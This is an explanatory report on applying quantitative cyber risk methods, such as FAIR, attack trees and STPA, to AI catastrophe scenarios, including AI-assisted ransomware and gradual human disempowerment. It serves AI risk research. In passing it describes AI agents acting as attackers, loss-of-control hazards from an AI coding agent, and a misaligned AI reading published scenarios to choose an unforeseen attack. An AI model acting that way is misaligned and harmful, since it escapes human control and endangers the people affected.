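# Applying quantitative cyber risk analysis to AI catastrophe scenarios

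## What cyber risk analysts measure and why it is being tried on AI

Cyber risk quantification estimates in numbers the harm that attacks on computer systems are likely to do. An analyst takes one feared event, such as a criminal gang locking a hospital's files and demanding payment (ransomware), and estimates how often somebody will attempt it, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a successful attack would cost. Organisations use the results to decide which defences are worth paying for. In the past two years, AI safety researchers have begun to apply the same procedure to harms that advanced AI systems might cause or help people to cause. Their cases include AI-assisted extortion, engineered epidemics, and AI systems that nobody can correct any longer.

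Each of these cases begins as a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and with what result. A threat model written in words can be persuasive without showing how large the danger is.

### Scenario, likelihood, consequence

Much of this work goes back to a definition from the years of argument over nuclear reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Every answer fills one line of a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, which they wrote as a set of triplets:

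R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

They distinguished risk from hazard, which means a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*.

They thought it was misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because this can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score. They preferred a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. In response to critics who worried about scenarios nobody had thought of, they suggested adding a row called "other" to the table of scenarios and asking what probability the evidence supports for it.

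Cyber risk analysts' most useful step for events without a track record was to distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the countable result of repeated trials. A probability, in their usage, is a numerical measure of what someone knows, so an analyst can assign one to an event that has never happened. On this view, a lack of data is a reason to use probability, because without enough data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Analysts need this definition to put a number on an AI catastrophe, but it is also the source of most of the doubt about such numbers.

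### FAIR from the top down

Cyber analysts needed something more specific than a table of scenarios, and many of them use Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, which Jack Jones created. Two bodies maintain versions of it: the FAIR Institute, a professional association, and The Open Group, a consortium that publishes technical standards. Both define risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In practice analysts turn the definition into two multiplications:

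Risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

The current standard, the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), describes each factor only as "derived from" the two below it, without a multiplication sign. The product in the first line gives an average loss per year, which is one way to summarise the risk. The standard also allows the kind of statement Kaplan and Garrick wanted, such as a 50% probability of losing more than $100,000 in the next twelve months.

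A loss event is the identifiable occurrence at which harm begins. A threat event is an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* gives the example of a hacker who attacks a web server and fails, which is a threat event but not a loss event. Threat events can also be accidental. If a technician trips over a power cord in a data centre, that is a threat event, and a loss event follows only if the plug comes out. Threat event frequency is the number of threat events per year. If an event can happen only once, The Open Group has analysts state its probability within a set period instead of a rate. Most companies have little need for this provision, but it is important for studying human extinction.

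An analyst who cannot estimate the number of attempts directly can instead estimate how often an attacker comes into contact with the target and how likely the attacker is to act on that contact. If the attacker can reason, that likelihood depends on the expected gain, the effort, and the risk of getting caught. AI could change all three, for instance by reducing the effort. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) also lists AI agents as possible threat actors, alongside cyber criminals and nation states.

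Susceptibility is the probability that an attempt becomes a loss event. Analysts can estimate it from the share of past attempts that succeeded, or by comparing the attacker's capability with the target's resistance strength. FAIR places both on a percentile scale. A password with a resistance strength at the 80th percentile stops the weaker 80% of attackers and fails against the rest, so its susceptibility is the probability that an attacker belongs to the stronger 20%. Because this scale is relative, it needs care when applied to AI. If a new tool makes every attacker more skilled by the same amount, their percentiles stay the same, and analysts have to lower the resistance strength of existing defences even though the defences have not changed.

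Older FAIR texts use "vulnerability" where current ones use "susceptibility". Tucker's *FAIR Standards Update* announced the change for version 3.0 of the FAIR Institute's model, while The Open Group keeps "vulnerability" and accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym. The newer term is clearer because security staff usually use "vulnerability" to mean a software flaw. A firm can have hundreds of such flaws and still have a susceptibility of 2% to a particular attack.

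That leaves loss magnitude, the harm from one loss event. Primary losses follow directly from the event: staff who cannot work, the cost of the response, equipment to replace. Secondary losses arise when other people react, as when customers leave, regulators impose fines or victims sue. They do not follow every time, so the analyst estimates what share of loss events will provoke them and how much they then cost. (FAIR calls this share the "secondary loss event frequency", although it is a percentage.)

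The Open Group measures losses from the perspective of the "primary stakeholder", the organisation that owns the asset or is accountable for it. If a payment processor is breached and thieves defraud its customers, the customers' losses count only to the extent that they cost the processor money, for example through lawsuits or credit monitoring. This is reasonable for a company's budget but wrong for a catastrophe, because an analyst who applies FAIR to an AI-assisted epidemic has to count the harm to everyone, in deaths as well as money. The FAIR Institute's standard permits non-financial units, but the analyst must deliberately change the stakeholder.

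### One small office

Suppose a small accounting office worries about fraudulent invoices. Thieves send it 40 convincing fakes a year, and the staff pay one in a hundred. Each payment costs the office $6,000 directly. In one case out of five a client finds out and leaves, which costs another $20,000. (The figures are invented.)

Loss event frequency = 40 a year × 0.01 = 0.4 a year

Loss magnitude = $6,000 + (0.20 × $20,000) = $10,000

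Risk = 0.4 a year × $10,000 = $4,000 a year

So the office should expect to pay a fake invoice about once every two and a half years, and to lose $4,000 a year on average. People make mistakes even in calculations this short. The FAIR Institute's blog post *FAIR Risk Terminology* multiplies ten lost laptops a year by a 1% chance that each loss exposes data, and gives the result as one exposure a year instead of one every ten years.

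The example also shows why Kaplan and Garrick objected to describing a risk only by its average loss. An office with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $4 million has the same average annual loss, $4,000, but it loses nothing in nearly every year and closes in the year the loss occurs. AI catastrophes are mostly of this second type, so an average alone seldom describes them adequately.

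### The route: attack trees

FAIR uses a single number for the chance that an attempt succeeds, which doesn't show how the attacker gets in. Analysts map the possible routes with an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the idea to programmers with the example of opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or exploit a bad installation. Any one of these is enough, so the tree joins them with OR. Further down the tree, a burglar who wants to overhear the combination must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud, so the tree joins these two conditions with AND.

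For the accounting office, the goal at the top of the tree is to get the office to pay a thief. On one branch, a forged message from the boss persuades a clerk to pay. On another, the thief gets into a supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with changed bank details, and the clerk pays without telephoning to check. The second attack fails if any one of its steps fails, so a rule that clerks must telephone to check can be worth more to the office than a better spam filter.

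Schneier assigned values to the lowest points of the tree, such as what each step would cost or whether it required special equipment, and carried them upward to find the cheapest attack. Probabilities can be carried up the tree in a similar way, though the arithmetic has its own pitfalls. His larger example, a tree for the email encryption program PGP, showed that an attacker would do far better to record the victim's keystrokes than to break the encryption, even though people worried about PGP argued over the length of its encryption keys. A threat model for AI can go wrong in the same way if it focuses on the step where an AI system looks most impressive when a more mundane step is the one limiting attackers.

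The two tools fit together fairly well. FAIR supplies the rate of attempts and the size of the loss, which an attack tree leaves out. FAIR also uses a single number for the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the tree breaks that number down by showing the different ways an attack could work.

### What AI developers do instead

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems manage catastrophic risk mainly through capability thresholds rather than quantitative risk analysis. They publish safety frameworks that describe levels of dangerous capability, test their models for those capabilities, and commit to added safeguards once a model reaches a described level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. The lower, High, covers capability that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and the upper, Critical, covers capability that could open new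 pathways.

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model, and within days concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then tightened its security controls, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, and monitored everything the model did as an agent. The announcement contains no estimate of how many additional attacks Astra might make possible, how many would succeed, or what they would cost.

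OpenAI counts an outcome as severe harm if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it chooses which capabilities to track with such outcomes in mind. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's capability levels are not explicitly linked to those figures. The paper calls for OpenAI to state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

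Other developers use terms closer to those of risk analysis. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares Google DeepMind's cyber threshold with those of its competitors. DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", with no figure for "severe". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still maps capability thresholds to safeguards, but also requires regular Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. An overall assessment in words also does not provide an estimate of attempts, successes and losses.

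Capability thresholds are useful because a company can test for a capability before anyone is harmed and without statistics about criminals. OpenAI could act on Astra in days, whereas an estimate of harm would have taken longer, and people would have argued about each term in it.

### The case for estimating harm

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and their collaborators argued for going further. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) drew lessons from nuclear power, aviation and other industries. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) turned those lessons into a six-step procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack.

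Touzet and colleagues start from the distinction between hazard and risk. They argue that a model's capability is a source of risk, so a test score is an input to a risk estimate and can't replace it. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, developers are measuring the hazard. The risk also depends on who gets access to the model, what those people want, and how well their targets defend themselves.

A developer who measures only capability therefore cannot work out how far a safeguard reduces risk or show that the reduction is enough. This is Murray and colleagues' first criticism of current practice. The accounting office can calculate the reduction: if a rule about telephone calls cuts its susceptibility from 1% to 0.25%, its expected loss falls from $4,000 to $1,000 a year, so the rule is worth having if it costs less than $3,000 a year. A framework in which capability level X triggers safeguard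 Y has no estimate of the original risk, so developers cannot use it to calculate the reduction.

Anterola and colleagues take a regulator's perspective and propose expected harm as a common unit for companies' thresholds. Each company words its thresholds differently, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, and a company with looser wording puts pressure on the others to match it. The proposed formula is essentially FAIR's with different symbols. For each pathway, the sequence of steps from a source of danger to the harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They calculate this once without AI assistance (the baseline) and once with it, and the difference is the uplift. They also let the result vary with how the model is released. A model whose weights anyone can download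 may do more harm than the same model behind a monitored service, because users can strip out its safety training, but a test of capability alone would give both the same score.

Numerical predictions also make errors easier to find. If a company predicts that a model will "significantly" raise the damage from cybercrime, almost any outcome will fit. A prediction of a tenfold rise can be shown to be wrong, and the company can then look for the term it misestimated. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No AI developer could currently show that it met a standard of that kind.

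These points support trying the approach more than they show that anyone has succeeded with it. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as illustrative, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any figure. A poor number may even be worse than none if officials mistake its precision for knowledge. The SaferAI method is also limited in scope. Its developers do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. Even the first term is difficult to estimate for these harms, because it is hard to count loss events when nobody can identify the moment the harm begins.

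It is an open question which AI threat models can be broken down into attempts, chances of success and losses. A harder question is whether the resulting estimate means anything for an event that is very rare or has never happened, since an analyst can always fill in the terms and multiply them.

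## Step 1: Turn the threat model into a defined loss scenario

An analyst cannot estimate how often something happens until it is clear what would count as its happening, and most AI threat models are too loose for that. The first step is to rewrite the threat model so that it names an actor, a target, a route, a loss event, a unit of harm and a time period. Take the claim that AI will make ransomware worse. Rewritten, it might look like this:

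| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal gang of middling skill that uses AI |
| Target | A small company with data worth stealing |
| Route | The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's files and then encrypts them |
| Loss event | The encryption finishes and the company can no longer open its files |
| Unit of harm | US dollars |
| Period | One year |

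The table shows choices that the original claim left implicit, such as which event counts as the loss. Gangs of this kind often demand two payments, one for the decryption key and one for a promise not to publish the files they copied. As the loss event is written, a gang that copies the files but loses its access before encrypting them has not caused one. The analyst could define the loss event as the theft instead, which would give more loss events and probably a smaller average loss. Either definition works as long as the frequency and the magnitude refer to the same event.

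The loss event is usually the hardest field to fill. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes, with an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that "successfully destabilizes a democratic election". Two analysts counting these events in the same year's elections would probably get different totals, which is a sign that the event still needs a definition. They could agree on how many elections courts annulled because of AI-generated material, but that count would leave out every election in which the disinformation worked and the result stood.

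Probability theory also requires events that people can describe and tell apart, as *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs.

The choice of unit also determines which harms the estimate leaves out. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues measured annual damage in dollars for all their cyber scenarios, although an attack on a water plant could kill people. Their figures for such attacks therefore understate the harm unless they include a dollar value for any deaths.

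### From 560 combinations to nine

Any area of risk contains more scenarios than anyone can model. Murray and colleagues began with lists of actors, targets and attack routes. The actors came from the research institute RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists (OC1, for "operational capacity") to the most capable states (OC5). The targets came from the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure sectors. The routes were seven types of attack, such as phishing, from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The lists gave 560 combinations, presumably five levels times the sixteen American sectors times seven types of attack.

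Four rules brought the number down. The researchers favoured attacks that the historical record shows to be common. They dropped unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists against critical infrastructure, and any scenario in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. They also removed near-duplicates. Along the way they grouped the sectors into four kinds of target and redefined the routes, because phishing, for instance, is only one step in an attack. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list over several rounds, and nine scenarios remained:

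| Actor | Target | Route |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or data | Deception by email |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and password-stealing software, to gain access for resale |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small company | Ransomware through internet-facing software |
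| OC3 | Large company | Ransomware through internet-facing software |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure site | Sabotage of industrial controls by way of the office network |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure site | Sabotage of industrial controls by way of the office network |
| OC5 | Targets of state espionage | Malware that changes its form, then data theft |

The researchers varied only the size of the target within the ransomware scenarios and within the sabotage scenarios, to see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims. No scenario for the fourth kind of target, transport and emergency services, remained in the final set. Because the researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, the average uplift across the nine is weak evidence of AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

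The first rule openly favours attacks that have already happened, and the second does so indirectly, because people judge what is realistic largely by what they have seen. The starting lists have the same bias. The routes come from past incidents, and RAND's scale describes operations by people, so an AI agent acting on its own has no obvious place on it. Experts had suggested to Murray and colleagues that AI might bring new actors, targets and routes at the same time, for example an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI worm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that such attacks would make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following twelve months. Even a small number of attacks could still cause much of the harm, though. The paper was published in December 2025, so the twelve months have passed and the list is due for review.

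### Five questions for a scenario

Once the fields are full, an analyst can check whether the scenario will bear numbers.

1. **Is there a recognisable loss event?** Two people with the same records should arrive at the same count.
2. **Can the analyst name every step, and can each step fail?** If a step cannot fail, there is no probability to estimate and no place for a defence.
3. **Is there a rate, or a probability per period, with some evidence behind it?** Past cases, comparable events or structured expert judgement all count as evidence. A guess does not.
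4. **Could a measurement change the success probability?** The analyst should be able to name a test result that would raise or lower the estimate.
5. **Does the harm have a unit and a range?** "Catastrophic" is neither.

A threat model survives, survives in part or fails on each question. It survives in part if the answer holds for only some of the pathway or rests on poorly supported judgement. A threat model that fails either of the first two questions fails as a whole, because there is then nothing for the numbers to measure. One that survives all five survives as a whole, and any other result counts as surviving in part. The grade shows whether the threat model is suited to analysis in terms of attempts, chances of success and losses. It doesn't show how worried anyone should be, since a threat model that fails may describe a greater danger than one that survives.

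### Threat models without a moment of loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to seize it. It holds that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. By its figures, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive than one that depends on their taxes, a pattern already seen in oil states.

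Competition drives the change, because firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or grow richer while their share of influence over the economy and the state shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

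The six fields are hard to fill in for this argument. The actor is every firm, ministry and customer that picks the better product, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone deliberately planning the outcome. The target is everyone. There is no loss event, since in the relative version growth figures could look excellent throughout. The harm is a loss of influence, which nobody knows how to measure, and the argument doesn't specify a time period.

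The route is the deepest problem, because it runs in a circle. One might expect the state to correct the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them, so the fix would weaken people's hold on the state. An attack tree runs only upward and has no way to bring the result back to the bottom. To represent a circle, an analyst needs equations in which each system changes the other:

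economy next year = economy this year + *k* × state this year

state next year = state this year + *k* × economy this year

Here "economy" and "state" stand for the share of human influence already lost in each, and *k* for how strongly a loss in one spreads to the other. Suppose the share is 10% in both (all these figures are invented). If *k* is 0.1, nearly all human influence is lost after 24 years. If *k* is 0.05, that takes 47 years. If the two systems repair each other, so that *k* is −0.1, the loss shrinks to under 1% in 24 years. Nobody has measured *k*, and the dispute over checks and balances is about whether it is positive or negative. None of the three versions includes an attempt, a success, or a single year in which the loss occurs.

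*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which presents itself as a mechanism-based critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In a risk model, that assumption would be a step with its own chance of failing.

A wider set of cases comes from Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, who wrote out a hazard, an event and a consequence for six kinds of AI catastrophe without assigning probabilities or severities. The format suits biological and chemical weapons (somebody releases an agent) and cyberattacks (somebody carries one out). It also shows where the trouble starts in three of the others:

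- For gradual loss of control the event is "AI displaces human labour", a trend that would take years and has no date.
- For environmental harm the event is the growing use of carbon-intensive energy by data centres. Chin notes that the harm builds up continuously and that no single event triggers it.
- For geopolitical conflict the hazard is a world made unstable by the race to develop AI, and the event "could be triggered by any event".

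With gradual disempowerment added, the grades are as follows.

| | Loss event | Steps | Rate or probability | Measurement | Harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Survives in part | Fails |
| Gradual loss of control | Fails | Survives in part | Fails | Fails | Survives in part | Fails |
| Environmental harm | Fails | Survives | Fails | Fails | Survives | Fails |
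| Geopolitical conflict | Survives | Fails | Survives in part | Fails | Survives | Fails |

The war and environmental harm scenarios fail for different reasons. A war is easy to recognise, historians have counted past wars, and harm can be measured in deaths. But the scenario does not specify a route to war. If any incident can start one, an analyst cannot list the steps or separate AI's share of the risk from other causes of conflict between states. Environmental harm does have a clear sequence of steps, from demand for AI to data centres to emissions. Each step can fail, for instance if the electricity is clean, and emissions can be measured in tonnes. But the scenario involves no attempts that succeed or fail, so FAIR is the wrong tool, and an analyst would do better with emissions accounts and a climate model.

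For the first two there is no such replacement at hand. Both are diffuse harms, which SaferAI's researchers do not claim to cover.

### What an analyst can do instead

One reply is to track indicators of how much people still matter to the economy and the state, such as labour's share of income, households' share of spending, and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Kulveit and colleagues call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment. Indicators would show whether the process they describe is under way and how fast it is moving, but not the probability of catastrophe or the amount of harm. They could also mislead, because labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and generous redistribution could keep household spending steady while people lost influence.

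Another reply is to model events along the way. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in value. Automated trading had taken years to spread, but the crash had a specific date and a measurable loss. An analyst could, and probably should, apply the whole FAIR procedure to similar failures of AI-run markets or public services. But gradual disempowerment can happen without a crash, so a model of accidents could show a low and falling risk throughout the process.

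The most developed alternative gives up on estimating likelihood altogether. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method from safety engineering for finding accidents in which nothing has broken. Its vocabulary is simple. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a controller is an algorithm, person or organisation that can make decisions or act to control something. It influences the process through control actions and learns about it through feedback. The analyst proceeds in four stages:

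1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that can lead to a loss.
2. Draw the controllers, with their control actions and their feedback.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning those that would bring about one of the hazards.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that an unsafe action can occur even when every component operates properly. In an example from Touzet and colleagues about the release of an AI model, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the human override comes too late.

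Chin recommends STPA for nonlinear risks, and it covers part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. For example, a parliament might oversee an agency run mostly by AI. The control action is the annual budget, and the feedback is a report that the agency's AI drafts. Approving the budget based on a report that no member can check is an unsafe control action. An analyst can identify this action and propose a remedy without knowing when parliament lost control.

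The drawback of STPA is that it lists hazards without estimating their magnitude. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it and two related methods to an AI coding agent working inside an AI developer. They didn't use fault trees or event trees, because these trace harm to the failure of parts and assume a clear trigger, which gradual cases may lack. They declined to rank the hazards they found because estimates from the public record would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They also acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. A developer can use STPA to identify which control to repair, but not to estimate whether the repair would halve the risk or barely change it, which was the main reason for wanting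 numbers.

STPA also needs a boundary within which somebody has some control. A company has one, but it is harder to say where a civilisation's boundary lies or who the controller is, so the method works better on single institutions than on the loop that connects them.

### Scenarios nobody has written down

All of this assumes that somebody has already thought of the threat model. (Missing a branch inside a known scenario is a separate problem.) Kaplan and Garrick put the scenarios nobody has thought of in an "other" row, and Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to take scenarios out of that row one at a time. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on the historical record sees only the first group and tends to assume that the worst past event is the worst possible one.

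The precedent comes from terrorism insurance, where an American law requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never taken place. In one exercise, the defined loss scenario is a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday in September 2023, with the wind from the southwest at 5 to 10 miles per hour.

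For AI, Carpenter and colleagues suggest a permanent version of the exercise. A public or private agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate community of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates its probability and cost. The agency adds the result to the estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the story and the numbers, and starts the next one. Underwriters who had no part in writing a gripping story are freer to call it wildly improbable, so the method could lower some fears as well as raise others.

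The core of their mathematics is short. Let λ be the yearly rate of an imagined catastrophe, ξ its average loss, and π the share of this risk that an analyst would pick up anyway, without organised speculation. The analyst's estimate then falls short by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters estimate that a hypothetical attack on a power grid would happen 0.02 times a year and cause $5 billion in losses each time (these figures are also invented). The expected loss is $100 million a year. An analyst who counts 30% of it misses $70 million a year.

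The formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate, so it proves less than it seems to. In the model, the underwriters' loss estimates can be wrong, but the errors are assumed to average out to zero. If underwriters exaggerate a risk badly enough, an analyst who has never heard of it can end up with a more accurate estimate. Carpenter and colleagues examine overanxious underwriters and concede that there is no reality check without an actual catastrophe.

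The Atlanta exercise is also a limited precedent because insurers estimate only the losses, given that the bomb has gone off. For AI catastrophes, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses. Detail makes the losses easier to estimate, since an insurer can look up which buildings stand downwind, but it makes the probability harder. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, and the useful figure is the chance of an attack of that kind on any city. Someone has to decide how broad a class of events each scenario represents, and that choice can change the estimate a thousandfold. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details of a scenario matter for inferring its frequency and severity.

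They acknowledge other gaps. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, but one successful attack may prompt a series of them. Scenario writers will tend to imagine things that resemble what they already know. A misaligned AI system might read the published scenarios and choose something else. Keeping some scenarios secret would guard against this, but it would also limit the information sharing that the scheme depends on. The model also deliberately excludes slow, continuous change to focus on sudden jumps, so gradual disempowerment falls outside this method too.

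The procedure also does not give a probability for scenarios nobody has imagined. More rounds add more estimates but leave the "other" row blank, and a long list may seem complete when it is not. An analyst can still keep the row in the table, state that the total covers only the listed scenarios, and treat that total as a minimum, as long as the estimates for those scenarios are not too high.

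## Step 2: Draw the pathway and combine its steps

After defining the loss event, the analyst works out how an attempt could lead to it. The analyst draws the steps as a diagram, gives each a probability, and chooses a rule for combining the probabilities into one number, called susceptibility in FAIR. The arithmetic is short, and most of the serious mistakes come from treating steps as unrelated when they share a cause, or from leaving out a route.

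### AND, OR and CHOICE

To build an attack tree, the analyst starts with the loss event and splits it until each piece, called a leaf, is small enough to judge. Schneier priced the leaves of his safe-cracking tree, then set the cost of each AND node to the sum of its branches and the cost of each OR node to that of its cheapest branch. In his example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner pays the employee enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the burglar switches to a $60,000 attack, so the higher pay adds only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

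Probabilities need different rules. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another, the rules are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR rule multiplies the chances of failure, because an attacker who can try every route fails only if all of them fail.

Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE node for routes that exclude each other. A thief can smuggle data out of a company inside ordinary-looking network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both risks exposure. If q is the share of attackers who pick each route, the success probability is a weighted average:

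CHOICE: P = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Suppose that one branch succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%. If the attacker needs both, the attacker's chance of success is 6%. If either will do and the attacker can try both, it is 44%. If the attacker can try only one, and 60% choose the better branch, it is 26%. An analyst who draws an OR when the attacker gets only one try therefore overstates the chance of success here by more than half.

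### Trees, catalogues and networks

Fault trees work backwards from a harm, and attack trees do the same where an adversary is involved. An event tree works forwards from a trigger and branches wherever a safeguard can hold or fail. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the trigger is the release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure. Analysts can also join a fault or attack tree to an event tree at a central event, forming a bow-tie diagram with causes on the left and consequences on the right.

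There are also catalogues of what cyberattackers do. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, which lists 14 tactics, or aims, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. It also lists techniques, the specific methods of achieving each tactic. A catalogue doesn't give probabilities or a fixed order, and a real attack may skip some tactics and repeat others.

*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, divides them into those descended from threat trees and those based on Bayesian networks. In a Bayesian network, an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it influences, and each node has a probability for every combination of its causes. Unlike a plain tree, it can therefore represent one cause that affects several steps. However, it can require many judgements, since a yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities.

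| Method | Use it when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or attack tree | The harm is clear and the ways of reaching it are not | Handles shared causes and feedback badly |
| Event tree | The trigger is clear and the outcome depends on which safeguards hold | Covers one trigger at a time |
| Catalogue of attack steps | The attack is of a familiar type but the targets vary | Contains only methods that people already know |
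| Bayesian network | Steps share causes, or new evidence will keep arriving | Needs many probabilities, and its arrows are hard to verify |

Analysts can also combine these methods. Murray and colleagues took their steps from ATT&CK, arranged them with AND, OR and CHOICE nodes, and put the result in a Bayesian network.

### Why SaferAI used a chain

Murray and colleagues decided not to model ransomware with a full attack tree for a typical company network. No single network could represent the variety of real ones, and AI may help attackers more against some than against others. Data on particular network set-ups are sparse. A full tree would also need more expert judgements than anyone could collect, and it would have so many dependencies to specify that the model could end up fitting noise.

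The model of each scenario is a chain of necessary steps, made up of those of the 14 tactics whose failure would end the attack. The model of ransomware against small companies keeps eleven. It leaves out persistence (keeping access after a restart, for example) because a fast gang can finish without it, and stealing credentials because it is useful but not essential. It also leaves out evading defences, which is essential but happens within the other steps, so a separate entry would count it twice. Two of the eleven, scouting for targets and gathering tools, have a success probability of 100%, because a gang that fails at them never launches an attack, and that failure should be accounted for in the number of attempts.

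The probability of the whole chain is

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

where s₁ is success at the first step and the vertical bar means "given". Unlike the simple AND formula, this one holds whether or not the steps are independent, as long as each probability really does take the earlier successes into account. To make the task manageable, the researchers asked experts to condition each step only on the one before. That gives the same answer if an attacker can't complete a step without having completed all the earlier ones, and if the experts keep this in mind.

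The chain has other limitations. Each step either succeeds or fails, so the model can't represent a gang that gets in but leaves traces that help defenders later. An attacker may also move between machines many times in one attack, and the expert has to give a single probability for all those moves.

A chain may also include steps that the loss event doesn't require. The ransomware chain includes copying the victim's files out of the network, because the scenario involves two ransom demands. A gang that encrypts the files without first copying them still causes a loss event as defined in Step 1, yet the attack counts as a failure in the chain. To make the two match, the analyst must either drop the copying steps from the chain or change the definition of the loss event.

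### How finely to split

Small steps are easier to judge. They show where a defence would do most good, and they are easier to match with AI benchmarks, which mostly test narrow skills. But Murray and colleagues point out that an expert asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on knowledge of how such attempts usually end, including attempts that use methods nobody would think to list. An analyst who splits the question into named methods loses that knowledge. The experts may also picture different attacks when they judge the pieces, so that the combined number matches none of the attacks they had in mind.

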